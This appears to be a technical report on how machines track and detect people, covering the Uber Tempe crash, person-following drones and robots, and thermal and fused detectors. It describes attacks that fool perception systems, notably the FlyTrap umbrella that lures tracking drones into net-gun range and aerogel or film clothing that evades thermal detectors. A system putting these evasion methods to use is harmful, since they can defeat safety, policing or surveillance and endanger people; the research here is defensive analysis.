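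The improvement makes tracking much slower. On an A100, a powerful data-centre processor, LiAM-SAM handled 5 frames a second with 4 people in view, and 2 frames a second with 30. A faster version doubled these rates or slightly more, but lowered HOTA by about 2 points. DanceTrack's videos run at 20 frames a second, so neither version could track them live. Nobody has published a test of LiAM-SAM against AdvTraj, and the trackers that Wang and colleagues fooled don't have this kind of memory.

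### The crash in Tempe

A car can also lose a person's history without confusing them with someone else. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had recorded.

The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and continued to detect her until the end. It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a likely goal based on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

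| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
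| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

She was walking across the road the whole time. The software could have detected this from a few of her successive positions, but it repeatedly started again without them. The effect was much like that of a broken track, even though the sensors hadn't lost her.

The software also mislabeled the pedestrian throughout. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Even with the right label, the software would not have assigned her a goal. It could still have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept the label "pedestrian" for long enough.

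The car still had enough room to stop when the label began to alternate. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres away and travelling at 72 km/h. Under Uber's braking limits, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when about 23 metres remained.

The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently, and it relied on the human operator to take over in an emergency. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about 6 seconds before the crash until about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car's factory-installed emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's software was driving. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to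 put one operator in each car instead of two.

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, at no more than 25 miles (40 km) an hour and again with two people in each car. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and its predictions allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and left the factory-installed braking system on.

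At the investigators' request, Uber replayed the crash in simulation with the new software. The software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away. It predicted that she would cross and braked in time to prevent the collision. The simulation included all the software changes at once, so it doesn't show whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough by itself.

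## Drones and robots that follow a person

A camera drone or a person-following robot steers by its track of a person, whereas the Uber car would have continued along its lane with or without a pedestrian to track. Each tracking error therefore moves the drone's or robot's camera and changes the next image. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the system's output affects its next input. If a robot tracks the wrong person for a second, it turns towards them, and its camera may no longer show the right person, who would still be in view of a fixed camera.

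The loop also corrects some errors. If one box is slightly too far to the left, the robot turns left, the person appears further right in the next frame, and an accurate box brings the robot back. Errors in changing directions tend to cancel out, while errors in the same direction keep pushing the robot off course. *Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) found a similar pattern when simulated robots were physically pushed. A steady push in one direction reduced the successes of three person-following models by 47 to 66%, while equally strong gusts in changing directions reduced them by 19 to 36%.

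### Keeping a distance by the size of a box

A typical camera drone follows a person with a single-target tracker. The drone turns, climbs or descends to keep the box in the middle of the picture, and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. The method works because a person's height in the image depends on distance:

p = f · s / d

Here p is the person's height in pixels, s their real height, d their distance from the camera, and f the camera's focal length in pixels. The drone can work without the values of f and s, because their product stays the same. If the person is 200 pixels high at 10 metres, the product is 2,000. When the person moves to 12 metres away, the box shrinks to 167 pixels, and the drone flies forward until the box is 200 pixels high again.

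If the tracker reports only half of the person's true height, it reports 100 pixels at 10 metres, so the drone moves closer. At 8 metres the true height is 250 pixels and the reported height is 125, which is still too small. At 5 metres the true height is 400 pixels, the reported height is 200, and the drone stops. In general, the drone stops at the original distance multiplied by the fraction of the height that the tracker reports.

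A constant error therefore brings the drone closer but doesn't make it crash. The drone crashes only if the reported fraction keeps falling. If the tracker switches at 5 metres to a detail half as large, the drone continues to 2.5 metres, and another such switch would bring it to 1.25 metres.

### An umbrella that pulls drones in

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at a security conference in February 2026, turned this weakness into an attack. The person being followed opens an umbrella with an adversarial pattern and points it at the drone. The tracker draws a small box around part of the pattern, so the drone moves closer, as if the person were walking away. An operator can reselect a target that the tracker has lost, but once the drone is close, someone on the ground can catch it with a net gun.

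The team computed the pattern in much the same way as adversarial clothing, but the goal was a small box inside the umbrella with a high confidence score, because a drone may ignore a box with a low score. The program also simulated the umbrella at shorter and shorter distances, so that the pattern would keep working as the drone approached. This produced a cascade of shapes, and the box covered less and less of the umbrella at close range. One pattern computed without the simulated approach resembled a standing person, and the tracker stayed on that figure at every distance.

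The figure's size determines where the drone stops. Suppose the umbrella is 1.2 metres across, its holder is 1.8 metres tall, and the figure fills half the umbrella's height. The box is then 0.6 metres tall, a third of the holder's height, so a drone that started 12 metres away stops 4 metres away.

In computer tests, the researchers compared their patterns with a photograph of the holder printed on the umbrella. They averaged success rates over many limits for the size of the box and its confidence score. The photograph scored 36%. The computed patterns scored 34% without the simulated approach and 54% with it. When both the person and the place were new, the photograph scored 13% and the full method 34%. These scores are based on the area of the box. Halving the area reduces the height to 71% of its original value, which would bring a drone from 12 metres only to about 8.5, although the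 paper equates halving the area with halving the distance.

### From a hand-carried drone to commercial ones

Xie and colleagues first tested printed umbrellas on a drone they had built, with trackers whose inner workings they knew. For safety, somebody carried the drone instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and moving forward until the tracker's box returned to its original size. Both umbrellas with the cascade design brought the drone within half a metre every time, while the four without it never did.

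The paper also reports that all six umbrellas had 100% success at bringing the drone within 9 metres, the assumed range of a net gun. This result means less than the half-metre one, because some trials started within that range. Even the half-metre result rests on only seven trials per umbrella, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%.

The team then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how the drones' trackers worked. Only the umbrella with the human-like figure fooled them.

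| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already in range | Already in range | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already in range | Already in range | 80% |

In one flight, the Mini 4 Pro's display showed the tracking box locking onto a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flew forward at 5 metres a second while descending at 2.5. The researchers also caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella. They suspect the two lighter drones lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro has. Geometry may explain part of the difference between the drones. To bring a drone to within half a metre, the box has to shrink to a quarter of the person's height if the drone starts 2 metres away, but to a twenty-fourth if it starts 12 metres away.

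A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten tests. Another computed pattern with similar brightness also failed, so the successful umbrella evidently worked because of its pattern. The cascade patterns, which worked best on a known tracker, transferred worse between trackers in computer tests, averaging a score of 4%, compared with 13% for the patterns without the simulated approach.

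### Range, angle and defences

In tests on phone footage, the umbrellas worked well up to 20 metres, which is about as far back as consumer drones follow people, and some still worked at 30 or 40 metres. Aim matters more than distance. In simulation, pointing the umbrella up to 10 degrees off target made little difference, but success fell sharply at 30 degrees, so the holder has to notice the drone and keep the umbrella pointed at it.

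Xie and colleagues tested three defences that look for inconsistencies. PercepGuard checks whether the tracker's bounding box moves and changes shape as a person's would. It raised an alarm in 61% of cases against the basic attack, but in only 3% after the researchers redesigned the pattern to produce a person-shaped box. VOGUES compares the tracker's output with a separate person detector and an estimate of the person's pose. It raised an alarm in 52% of cases against a redesigned pattern and in 66% against an ordinary umbrella, so it would often interrupt tracking when somebody opened an umbrella. VisionGuard monitors the drone's movement for sudden changes. It missed the attack in a simulated flight at every setting tested.

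The drone could also check the distance using its height and the camera's angle, without relying on the box's size. If it hovers 6 metres above flat ground and its camera points 30 degrees downwards at the person's feet, the feet are 12 metres away. However, an umbrella can hide the feet, and slopes make the estimate less accurate. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, suggests confirming the camera's output with other sensors, such as depth sensors. It notes that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, so it has nothing on board to check the tracking camera's output against.

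The researchers informed DJI and HoverAir before publishing. DJI confirmed this to Military.com (*What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, 2026) but declined to comment on the uses described because its products "are not intended for military purposes". The article mentions no fix and no response from HoverAir.

### Who would use it

The researchers describe both harmful and protective uses of the attack. Criminals could use it to evade police drones, and it could hamper border patrols, but a person being stalked could use it to bring down the drone harassing them (Bell, 2026, *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*). The *FlyTrap* paper adds that a captured drone's flight logs could help identify its pilot.

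The evidence is stronger for small consumer drones, which a stalker could easily buy, than for police drones. The paper mentions a police model with a 65× zoom that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away, much farther than the team tested any umbrella. Using an umbrella in self-defence is also risky, because a drone that comes within half a metre may hit the person holding the umbrella.

### Telling a robot whom to follow

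Ground robots that follow people carry luggage, assist patients or act as guides. The user can choose the person to follow by marking them on a screen or describing them in words. A description such as "the woman in the red coat" also works for someone who isn't yet in view, but the robot has to match the words to the right person.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *USS*, compared these methods in 320 trials with a humanoid robot. They trained the robot's models entirely in simulation and tested each method 20 times in each of four indoor settings. The target was in view at the start of every trial.

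| Setting | Description | Box | Point | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow corridor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other pedestrians | 75% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Long route with turns | 70% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Similar clothing | 45% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

In the last setting, both people wore black tops and only their trousers differed. The description was enough to identify the right person, so the robot caused the failures. The difference between 9 and 18 successes out of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gaps of one to three trials in the middle rows may well be.

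Following a person through a real crowd is harder. For *TPT-Bench*, Ye, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had students push a cart with cameras behind a walking person through canteens, markets and metro stations at busy times. The person disappeared from view about 45 times per recording, or once every nine seconds on average. The camera covered all directions, so people and objects in the way probably caused most of these gaps. Single-target trackers and trackers that follow everybody both handle long gaps poorly, so recent robots add re-identification.

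A robot can take several seconds to re-identify the person it is following. In real following trials in *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026), re-identification took more than six seconds in two cases because the person had changed their appearance, for example their clothing, while out of view. In another video, the tracker changed the number it had assigned to the target three times in 1.4 seconds, too fast for re-identification to correct each change. The robot still completed every following task without human help.

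*DobotTrack* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for newer models on EVT-Bench, a simulated test in which the robot gets a description of the target. A run succeeds if the robot ends up facing the right person from 1 to 3 metres away.

| Model | Success, target alone | Success, other people present | Hit the target, other people present |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightNav-0 | 91.7% | 82.6% | 4.6% |
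| ReferTrack | 89.4% | 73.3% | 7.6% |
| DobotTrack | 90.2% | 72.5% | 8.3% |
| OmTrackVLA | 81.4% | 41.5% | 11.3% |

The models differ much more when other people are present, partly because of differences in memory. DobotTrack stores a compressed version of earlier frames. In one comparison, focusing the compression on the target raised the success rate with other people present from 55.3% to 67.6%. The gain was less than half as large when the target was alone.

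### Searching for somebody who has disappeared

A robot first has to detect that the person is out of view. The *USS* models estimate the probability that the person is visible. If that probability falls below 0.5, the robot can continue briefly along the path it had already predicted, which is enough if the person soon reappears.

For longer gaps, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *RPF-Search*, distinguish between a wall and a pedestrian in the way. If the target's box overlapped another pedestrian's before it disappeared, the program assumes that this pedestrian is hiding the target. The robot overtakes a slow pedestrian if there is room, and otherwise follows behind until the target reappears. If a wall or corner is hiding the target, the robot searches:

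1. List the places where the robot's map ends, such as doorways and corners.
2. Discard those the person could not have reached yet. After 4 seconds at no more than 1.5 metres a second, for example, a doorway 9 metres away is too far.
3. Score the rest by the person's predicted path, the unexplored space each would reveal and the risk of collision.
4. Go to the best one, update the map and repeat.

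The search ends when the program has recognised the target in more than five frames in a row. The team ran each scenario 100 times in simulation, with a limit of three minutes:

| Scenario | Go to where the person was last seen | Go there, then explore | RPF-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 8% | 77% | 100% |
| Room 2 | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| Room 3 | 1% | 65% | 100% |
| One slow pedestrian in the way | 0% | 51% | 97% |
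| One pedestrian slowing down | 0% | 79% | 100% |
| Several pedestrians in the way | 0% | 10% | 92% |

When the robot could not overtake the slow pedestrian, its success rate fell from 97% to 25%, because it stayed behind the pedestrian while the target walked away and turned a corner. The researchers designed these scenarios themselves, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to other buildings. *Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the robot predicts the person's path from a map once ordinary motion prediction has failed.

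Each of the three models that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested is a single network that turns video and a description directly into movements, with no separate search program. When a simulated bump turned the robot so far that the target left the picture, the models lost 81 to 95% of their successes. They turned back in the right direction barely more often than chance. One model turns 9 degrees per step, so if the person is 60 degrees to the left, facing them again takes about 7 steps to the left or 33 to the right.

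The images contain the missing information, because the whole scene shifts when the robot turns. Zlotnikov and colleagues could read the direction of the turn from the networks' internal signals, but this information had little effect on the robot's next movement. When a simple program received the true direction and steered the robot back, all three models found the target again more often. Extra training on a small amount of data also helped the one model they retrained.

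### Stopping or following the wrong person

A robot that isn't sure whether the person ahead is its target can stop, or it can follow and risk being wrong. Suppose the probability that this is the right person is q, an unnecessary stop costs S, and following the wrong person costs W. Following is the better choice if

q > W / (W + S)

A robot carrying somebody's luggage through an airport should have a high threshold. If following a stranger is nine times as bad as a short delay, the robot should follow only when q, the probability that it has the right person, is above 0.9. A drone filming a skier can use a lower threshold, because filming the wrong skier for a few seconds may matter little, while stopping may lose the right one for good. If stopping is nine times as bad as following the wrong skier, the threshold is 0.1. The threshold is harder to set for a police drone, since stopping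 by mistake lets a suspect escape and following the wrong person may send officers after someone innocent.

Losing the target and following a stranger both get worse the longer they last. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second gets more than 8 metres ahead during a six-second stop. A robot that follows a stranger may move away from its target just as fast, and it may also store the stranger's appearance as the target's. The success rates in the *USS* trials can't show which error is more common, because either one counted as a failure.

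The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of q, which an attacker can corrupt. FlyTrap's pattern raises the tracker's confidence, so a drone that stops only when confidence is low would keep flying towards the umbrella. *Banshee* (2026) reports that a sound attack on a commercial drone's stabilised camera made the drone switch to the wrong target in 60% of flight trials.

Stopping doesn't rule out collisions either. *VLX-Go* (2026) reports 170 collisions in 1,405 simulated runs among other people. In 82 of the collisions, the robot was moving slowly, standing still or reversing. Further training reduced the total to 142, but these low-speed collisions rose slightly to 86.

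## Thermal cameras, radar, lidar and other sensors

A second sensor helps a tracker most when it measures something the first one doesn't. An ordinary camera records reflected light, so darkness, matching colours and printed patterns can defeat it. Thermal cameras, depth cameras, lidar and radar rely on other signals, but they have weaknesses too.

### What each sensor measures

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit. The power a surface emits per square metre is

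M = ε · σ · T⁴

where T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is a physical constant. The emissivity ε runs from 0 to 1. It is above 0.9 for skin and most cloth, and can be below 0.1 for polished metal. Skin at 30 °C emits about 31% more than a wall of equal emissivity at 10 °C, whatever the light and whatever their colours. If the wall is also at 30 °C, the difference disappears.

Lidar measures distance: a laser pulse that comes back after 67 nanoseconds has hit something 10 metres away. Depth cameras measure the distance at every pixel, usually over a shorter range, by comparing the views from two lenses or by projecting infrared light. Radar does the same job with radio waves, though much more coarsely. It also measures speed, because a moving object changes the frequency of the echo by

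Δf = 2 · v · f / c

where v is the object's speed towards the radar, f the radar's frequency and c the speed of light. Someone who walks towards a 77-gigahertz car radar at 1.4 metres a second shifts the echo by about 720 hertz. Someone who crosses in front of it hardly shifts it at all.

| Sensor | Failures it should cure | Weaknesses of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Darkness, matching colours, printed patterns | Warm backgrounds, window glass, insulating clothes |
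| Depth camera | Matching colours, printed patterns | Short range, strong sunlight |
| Lidar | Darkness, matching colours, printed patterns | Few measurements on distant people, thick fog |
| Radar | Darkness, fog, matching colours, printed patterns | Coarse outlines, people standing still near larger objects |

None of these sensors can detect a person behind a concrete pillar. Wang and colleagues proposed measuring depth to prevent swapped identities, but this helps little when two people hug, because both bodies are at nearly the same distance. A thermal camera may show the pair as one warm shape.

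Unfamiliar shapes also remain a problem because, as *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) points out, many systems with both visible and thermal cameras still recognise people by their shape. A thermal detector trained only on people walking might also have missed the somersaulting Marines, despite their body heat. In the Tempe crash, radar and lidar both detected the victim, but the software failed to classify her correctly.

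### Combining two readings

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, distinguish four ways to combine a visible and a thermal camera:

- Early fusion joins the two images before detection, for example by adding a thermal value to each pixel's red, green and blue.
- Mid-fusion processes each image separately at first, then joins the features.
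- Late fusion makes predictions from each image and then merges them.
- Independent detectors keep their outputs separate, and another part of the system decides what to do with them.

In early and mid-fusion, the network learns from its training pictures how much weight to give each sensor. The other two need an explicit rule for disagreements. Suppose the thermal detector finds a person 80% of the time, the visible-light detector finds them 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A system that accepts a box from either detector finds the person 94% of the time, and one that requires both finds them 56% of the time. But if each detector also reports a false person in 5% of frames, the first system gives false alarms in almost 10% of frames and the second in at most 0.25%.

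If the person's coat matches the wall so well that the visible detector never finds them, a system that accepts a box from either detector still finds them 80% of the time, but one that requires both boxes never does. Averaging the scores can also fail. A thermal score of 0.9 and a visible score of 0.1 average 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 discards the person.

In *Strip-Fusion*, Kanu-Asiegbu, Jotwani and Du (2026) tested a network with a visible and a thermal branch, using a rule that drops any detection box from one branch that doesn't overlap a box from the other. A warm figure in the dark can still produce a box in both, because the branches exchange features first. On KAIST, a set of street scenes filmed from a car with both kinds of camera, the rule lowered the log-average miss rate from 8.65% to 8.02% when the network used three frames at a time, but raised it slightly, from 7.44% to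 7.53%, with single frames.

Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest using disagreement between the sensors as a warning. The system could then pass the case to an operator or a slower check. It would have to account for lighting, since at night a visible-light camera often misses people that the thermal camera detects.

The pictures also have to line up. If two cameras are 10 centimetres apart and each has a focal length of 500 pixels, a person 5 metres away appears 10 pixels further to one side in one picture than in the other. At 50 metres the shift is only 1 pixel, so no single correction works at every distance.

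### Gains at night and in partial occlusion

Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues compared detectors on 1,455 daytime and 797 night-time picture pairs from KAIST. The table gives log-average miss rates. The day and night columns exclude heavily occluded people and anyone under 55 pixels tall. The occlusion columns include people of every size.

| Detector | Day | Night | Partly hidden | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
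| YOLOv5, visible only | 19.0% | 30.8% | 52.9% | 63.6% |
| YOLOv5, thermal only | 24.8% | 15.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Strip-Fusion, single frames | 9.1% | 4.3% | 26.7% | 47.4% |
| MS-DETR | 7.8% | 3.2% | 23.6% | 48.7% |

Strip-Fusion starts from the same two YOLOv5 models, so it gives the fairest estimate of how much combining the images helps, although its extra layers and training may account for some of the gain. At night, its miss rate was about a seventh of the visible detector's and just over a quarter of the thermal detector's. By day, thermal alone did worse than visible alone, but combining them still roughly halved the visible detector's miss rate.

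Compared with the visible detector, the rate also fell by half for partly hidden people, by slightly more for people in full view (from 40.8% to 19.4%), and by only a quarter for heavily hidden people. A thermal camera therefore seems to improve detection generally, without solving occlusion. Using three frames instead of one lowered the rate for heavily hidden people further, to 41.1%, perhaps because some of them were easier to see a moment earlier. That version processed only 2.7 frames a second.

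### When fusion wastes a correct reading

A network that learns its own rule can pick up a bad one from its training data. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, examined KAIST and two other standard datasets. People appear in both the ordinary and thermal images by day, but mainly in the thermal images at night. They found no scenes in which something blocked a person's heat but left the person visible to the ordinary camera. A network trained on this data can learn that anything without a heat signal isn't a person.

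To test this, the team collected 1,000 picture pairs of the missing kind, filming eight volunteers from up to 15 metres away. In 737 pairs, the people stood behind window glass, which blocks thermal radiation. In the other 263, some wore firefighting gear or other insulating clothes. Four existing fusion models trained on KAIST had average precision scores from 3.6 to 37.0 on these pictures, although the people were easy to see in the visible-light images.

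The team's remedy makes separate predictions from each sensor as well as a combined one. If the two sensors disagree, the program computes

final score = combined score − score from thermal alone

It applies this during training too, so the network can't succeed on night scenes by relying on heat alone. Average precision on the new pictures rose to 70.4, even though the training data contained no such pictures. On KAIST, the overall miss rate hardly changed, but the night-time rate rose from 5.1% to 5.9%.

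The large improvement shows that the models had not been using all the usable information. But the comparison doesn't include a detector with only a visible camera, so it can't show whether adding the thermal camera made detection worse.

### Clothing that defeats thermal cameras

Printed colours hardly show in a thermal picture, so an attacker needs materials that change how much infrared radiation reaches the camera. Insulation keeps the outer surface of the clothing cool. Aerogel, a light insulating material, shows up as an almost uniform patch in thermal pictures, according to *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023). Metal film emits little infrared radiation and mostly reflects that of its surroundings. At 30 °C in surroundings at 10 °C, film with an emissivity of 0.1 emits and reflects only about 3% more radiation in total than the surroundings,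 compared with 31% more for skin.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, hid 36 small squares of aerogel inside a thin coat that looks ordinary to the eye. Their program chose the position and angle of each square to lower YOLOv9's score for a simulated person seen from all sides. It had only 108 numbers to adjust, compared with 112,500 for Wu and colleagues' printed pattern.

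In simulation, the success rate rose from 22% with 6 squares of insulation to 86% with 36, then fell slightly to 84% with 60. When volunteers wearing the coat crossed their arms, its success rate fell from 81% to 61% because their arms covered part of the pattern. The success rate stayed above 78% at distances of 3 to 8 metres, then fell quickly. The researchers also warn that above about 30 °C the aerogel is nearly as warm as the body, so the pattern fades.

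The coat designed against YOLOv9 alone fooled DINO, a transformer-based detector, only 19% of the time on film. Another coat, designed against three detectors that did not include DINO, fooled it 57% of the time.

### Clothing that defeats both kinds of camera

Detectors that combine visible-light and thermal images are harder to fool because a garment has to work in both. Laying aluminium film over a printed pattern dims the print, so Zhu, Zeng and colleagues divided a shirt and trousers into small squares, each either printed cloth or film. Their program had to choose the materials as well as the colours. At each step, it fixed the material of a random 70% of the squares and adjusted their colours, while for the other 30% it kept the colours and reconsidered the material.

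Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, made a black T-shirt with a hidden pattern. Heating pads turn the black dye transparent at about 30 °C, which reveals the pattern to an ordinary camera. The warm pads also form another pattern in the thermal image. The change takes 50 seconds, so a wearer would have to switch on the pads well before reaching the camera. A hot day might reveal the pattern even with the pads off.

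The table shows how each team tested its garment on people. The image counts include the comparison outfits.

| Garment | Camera | People and images | Distance | Success | Ordinary clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerogel coat, Zhu, Huang and colleagues | Thermal | 8 people, 6,000 images | 3, 5 and 7 m | 77–80% | 7–8% |
| Cloth and film, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues | Both | 5 people, 5,220 image pairs | 2–15 m | 61–79% | 9–20% |
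| Heated T-shirt, Long and colleagues | Both | No count given | Up to 30 m | Above 80% | Not given |

The evidence for the heated T-shirt is the weakest. In simulation, its patterns succeeded 80 to 89% of the time on one set of thermal pictures, but only 38 to 54% of the time on one set of ordinary ones. The shirt worked only when viewed from within 35 degrees of the front. The results from physical tests are mostly example pictures, which can't establish a success rate.

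The clothes made of cloth and film did best against the three fused detectors, succeeding 74 to 79% of the time. Against two independent YOLOv11 detectors, they succeeded 61% of the time with the visible-light detector and 64% with the thermal one. A system that accepts a detection from either would miss the wearer only when both fail. If their misses were independent, that would happen about 39% of the time, although the separate figures allow anything from 26 to 61%. A simple rule for combining the outputs could therefore detect the wearer more often than fusion does here.

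Patterns for these garments also transferred unevenly between detectors. In simulation, patterns designed against any one of the fused detectors fooled YOLOv11 at most 1% of the time, but fooled another pair of independent detectors, based on Deformable DETR, 49 to 92% of the time. A pattern designed against all four arrangements together fooled every detector tested, including those it was not designed for, at least 76% of the time.

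Lidar measures distance instead of colour or heat, so attacks on it use shapes and laser light. Zhu, Huang and colleagues describe earlier work in which a specially shaped object on the roof of a simulated car fooled a lidar detector, and other work with 3D-printed obstacles and lasers. These attacks concern driving and don't show how often such methods would hide a person.

### Mud, blankets and thermal cloaks

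The old advice to mask body heat with mud is only briefly sound. Wet mud emits infrared about as readily as skin, so it hides heat only while its surface is cool. Once the temperatures settle, the surface is warmer than the air by

(skin temperature − air temperature) · A / (A + L)

where A is the resistance to heat flow between the surface and the air, and L is the resistance of the covering layer. In light wind, A is roughly 0.1 in standard units. Five millimetres of wet mud has an L of about 0.005, and six millimetres of aerogel about 0.3. With skin at 33 °C and air at 10 °C, the mud settles near 32 °C and the aerogel near 16 °C. Evaporation keeps fresh mud cooler for a while, but a thin layer soon shows up almost as brightly as bare skin. A blanket or a screen of leaves held away from the body does better, because the air gap insulates.

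Even good insulation may not fool a detector. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the aerogel coat, tested four outfits on five volunteers at 3, 5 and 7 metres, with 900 frames for each outfit. Ordinary clothing lowered the average precision of YOLOv3 by 4.0%, fully insulated clothing by 22.8%, insulation in a random pattern by 28.3%, and insulation in a computed pattern by 64.6%. This is probably because a fully insulated person still has a human outline, only a colder one, while scattered patches of insulation break it up.

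Soldiers in Ukraine use thermal cloaks mainly against drones, whose human operators may notice different things than a detector would. Cooperativa's *Capas antidrones ayudan a hacer "invisibles" a los soldados ucranianos* (2026) reports that cloaks sewn by Ukrainian volunteers save lives. OKDIARIO's *En un pequeño taller de Kovel, voluntarias ucranianas fabrican más de 2.000* describes the same workshop more cautiously, reporting that its ponchos reduce contrast but don't make anyone invisible. The volunteers say that a covered soldier may look like a bush or tree from a drone 50 to 100 metres up. Neither article gives test results.

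Heat can also build up under a cover. UNN's *More than armor* says cheap ponchos reveal their wearers after about 20 minutes of active movement, but the article promotes a rival product and cites no measurements. A laboratory cloak steers heat around an object instead of insulating it, but 2+2's *Невидимість стала ближчою* (2026) reports that the cloak works only for heat from outside, so it can't hide a warm body.

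An ordinary camera can spot a person whose cloak hides them from a thermal camera. Világgazdaság's *Könnyűszerrel kiiktatják az orosz harci pingvineket az ukránok* (2026), which retells a Ukrainian report, says that drones hit three Russian soldiers in thermal ponchos within six days. The ponchos restricted the soldiers' sight, so the soldiers often moved by day, when drones with ordinary cameras could easily pick out white figures on brown fields. The article doesn't say how many wearers got through unnoticed, so it can't show how well the ponchos work against thermal cameras.

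## Why machine perception is brittle outside the laboratory

A machine's perception is brittle if its accuracy falls sharply after a change that would barely affect a person's. The fusion models that overlooked people in plain view behind window glass were brittle, as were the two cars in Kidd and Spivey's test that no longer braked for a mannequin once it wore reflective strips.

A detector that misses 30% of people in every city has a low score, but it isn't brittle. Nor is one that fails to find a camouflaged man at dusk if a guard can't find him either. To measure brittleness, an experimenter needs miss rates for both the machine and people, before and after the change:

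extra loss = (machine after − machine before) − (people after − people before)

If a detector's miss rate rises from 5% to 40% and people's rises from 2% to 6%, the detector's increase is 31 points larger. Few studies of person detection also measure how well people do the task, so most of the evidence rests on an assumption about human performance, for example that anyone who can recognise pedestrians in Los Angeles can also recognise them in Germany.

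### Detectors in unfamiliar cities

A cross-dataset test trains a detector on one collection of pictures and tests it on another. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020), Hasan, Liao and colleagues used Caltech, which was filmed from a car in Los Angeles, and CityPersons, which was filmed in 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The table gives log-average miss rates for people who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible.

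| Detector | Los Angeles, trained there | Los Angeles, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained there | CityPersons, trained in Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | 6.1% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 47.3% |
| CSP | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| BGCNet | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The first three detectors were designed for pedestrians. When they trained on data from Los Angeles, their miss rates there were as low as or lower than that of the general-purpose Cascade R-CNN. When they trained on CityPersons instead, their miss rates in Los Angeles more than doubled, and Cascade R-CNN did best. Hasan and colleagues also compared two versions of Faster R-CNN that differed only in their adaptations for pedestrians. After training on CityPersons, the adapted version had a lower miss rate on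 CityPersons (15.4% against 24.1%) but a higher one in Los Angeles (21.1% against 17.6%). Their follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), again found that general detectors usually transfer better.

A more recent test found an even larger loss. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues trained the detector YOLOv7 on 6,000 frames from KITTI, a German driving dataset. Its average precision for pedestrians was 88.0 on KITTI but 11.1 on BDD100K, a set of American driving pictures that includes night scenes. A model trained on BDD100K scored 67.3 on that dataset. The loss was smaller when the detector was trained on BDD100K and tested on KITTI, but its size is uncertain. The paper reports a score of 64.1 after training on 6,000 frames and 49.0 after training on 8,000, although more pictures should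 not make a detector worse.

These models started from random numbers, whereas most detectors in use start from a network already trained on a large collection of pictures. The 11.1 figure therefore shows how badly narrow training can fail, but it probably overstates how badly a typical product would do.

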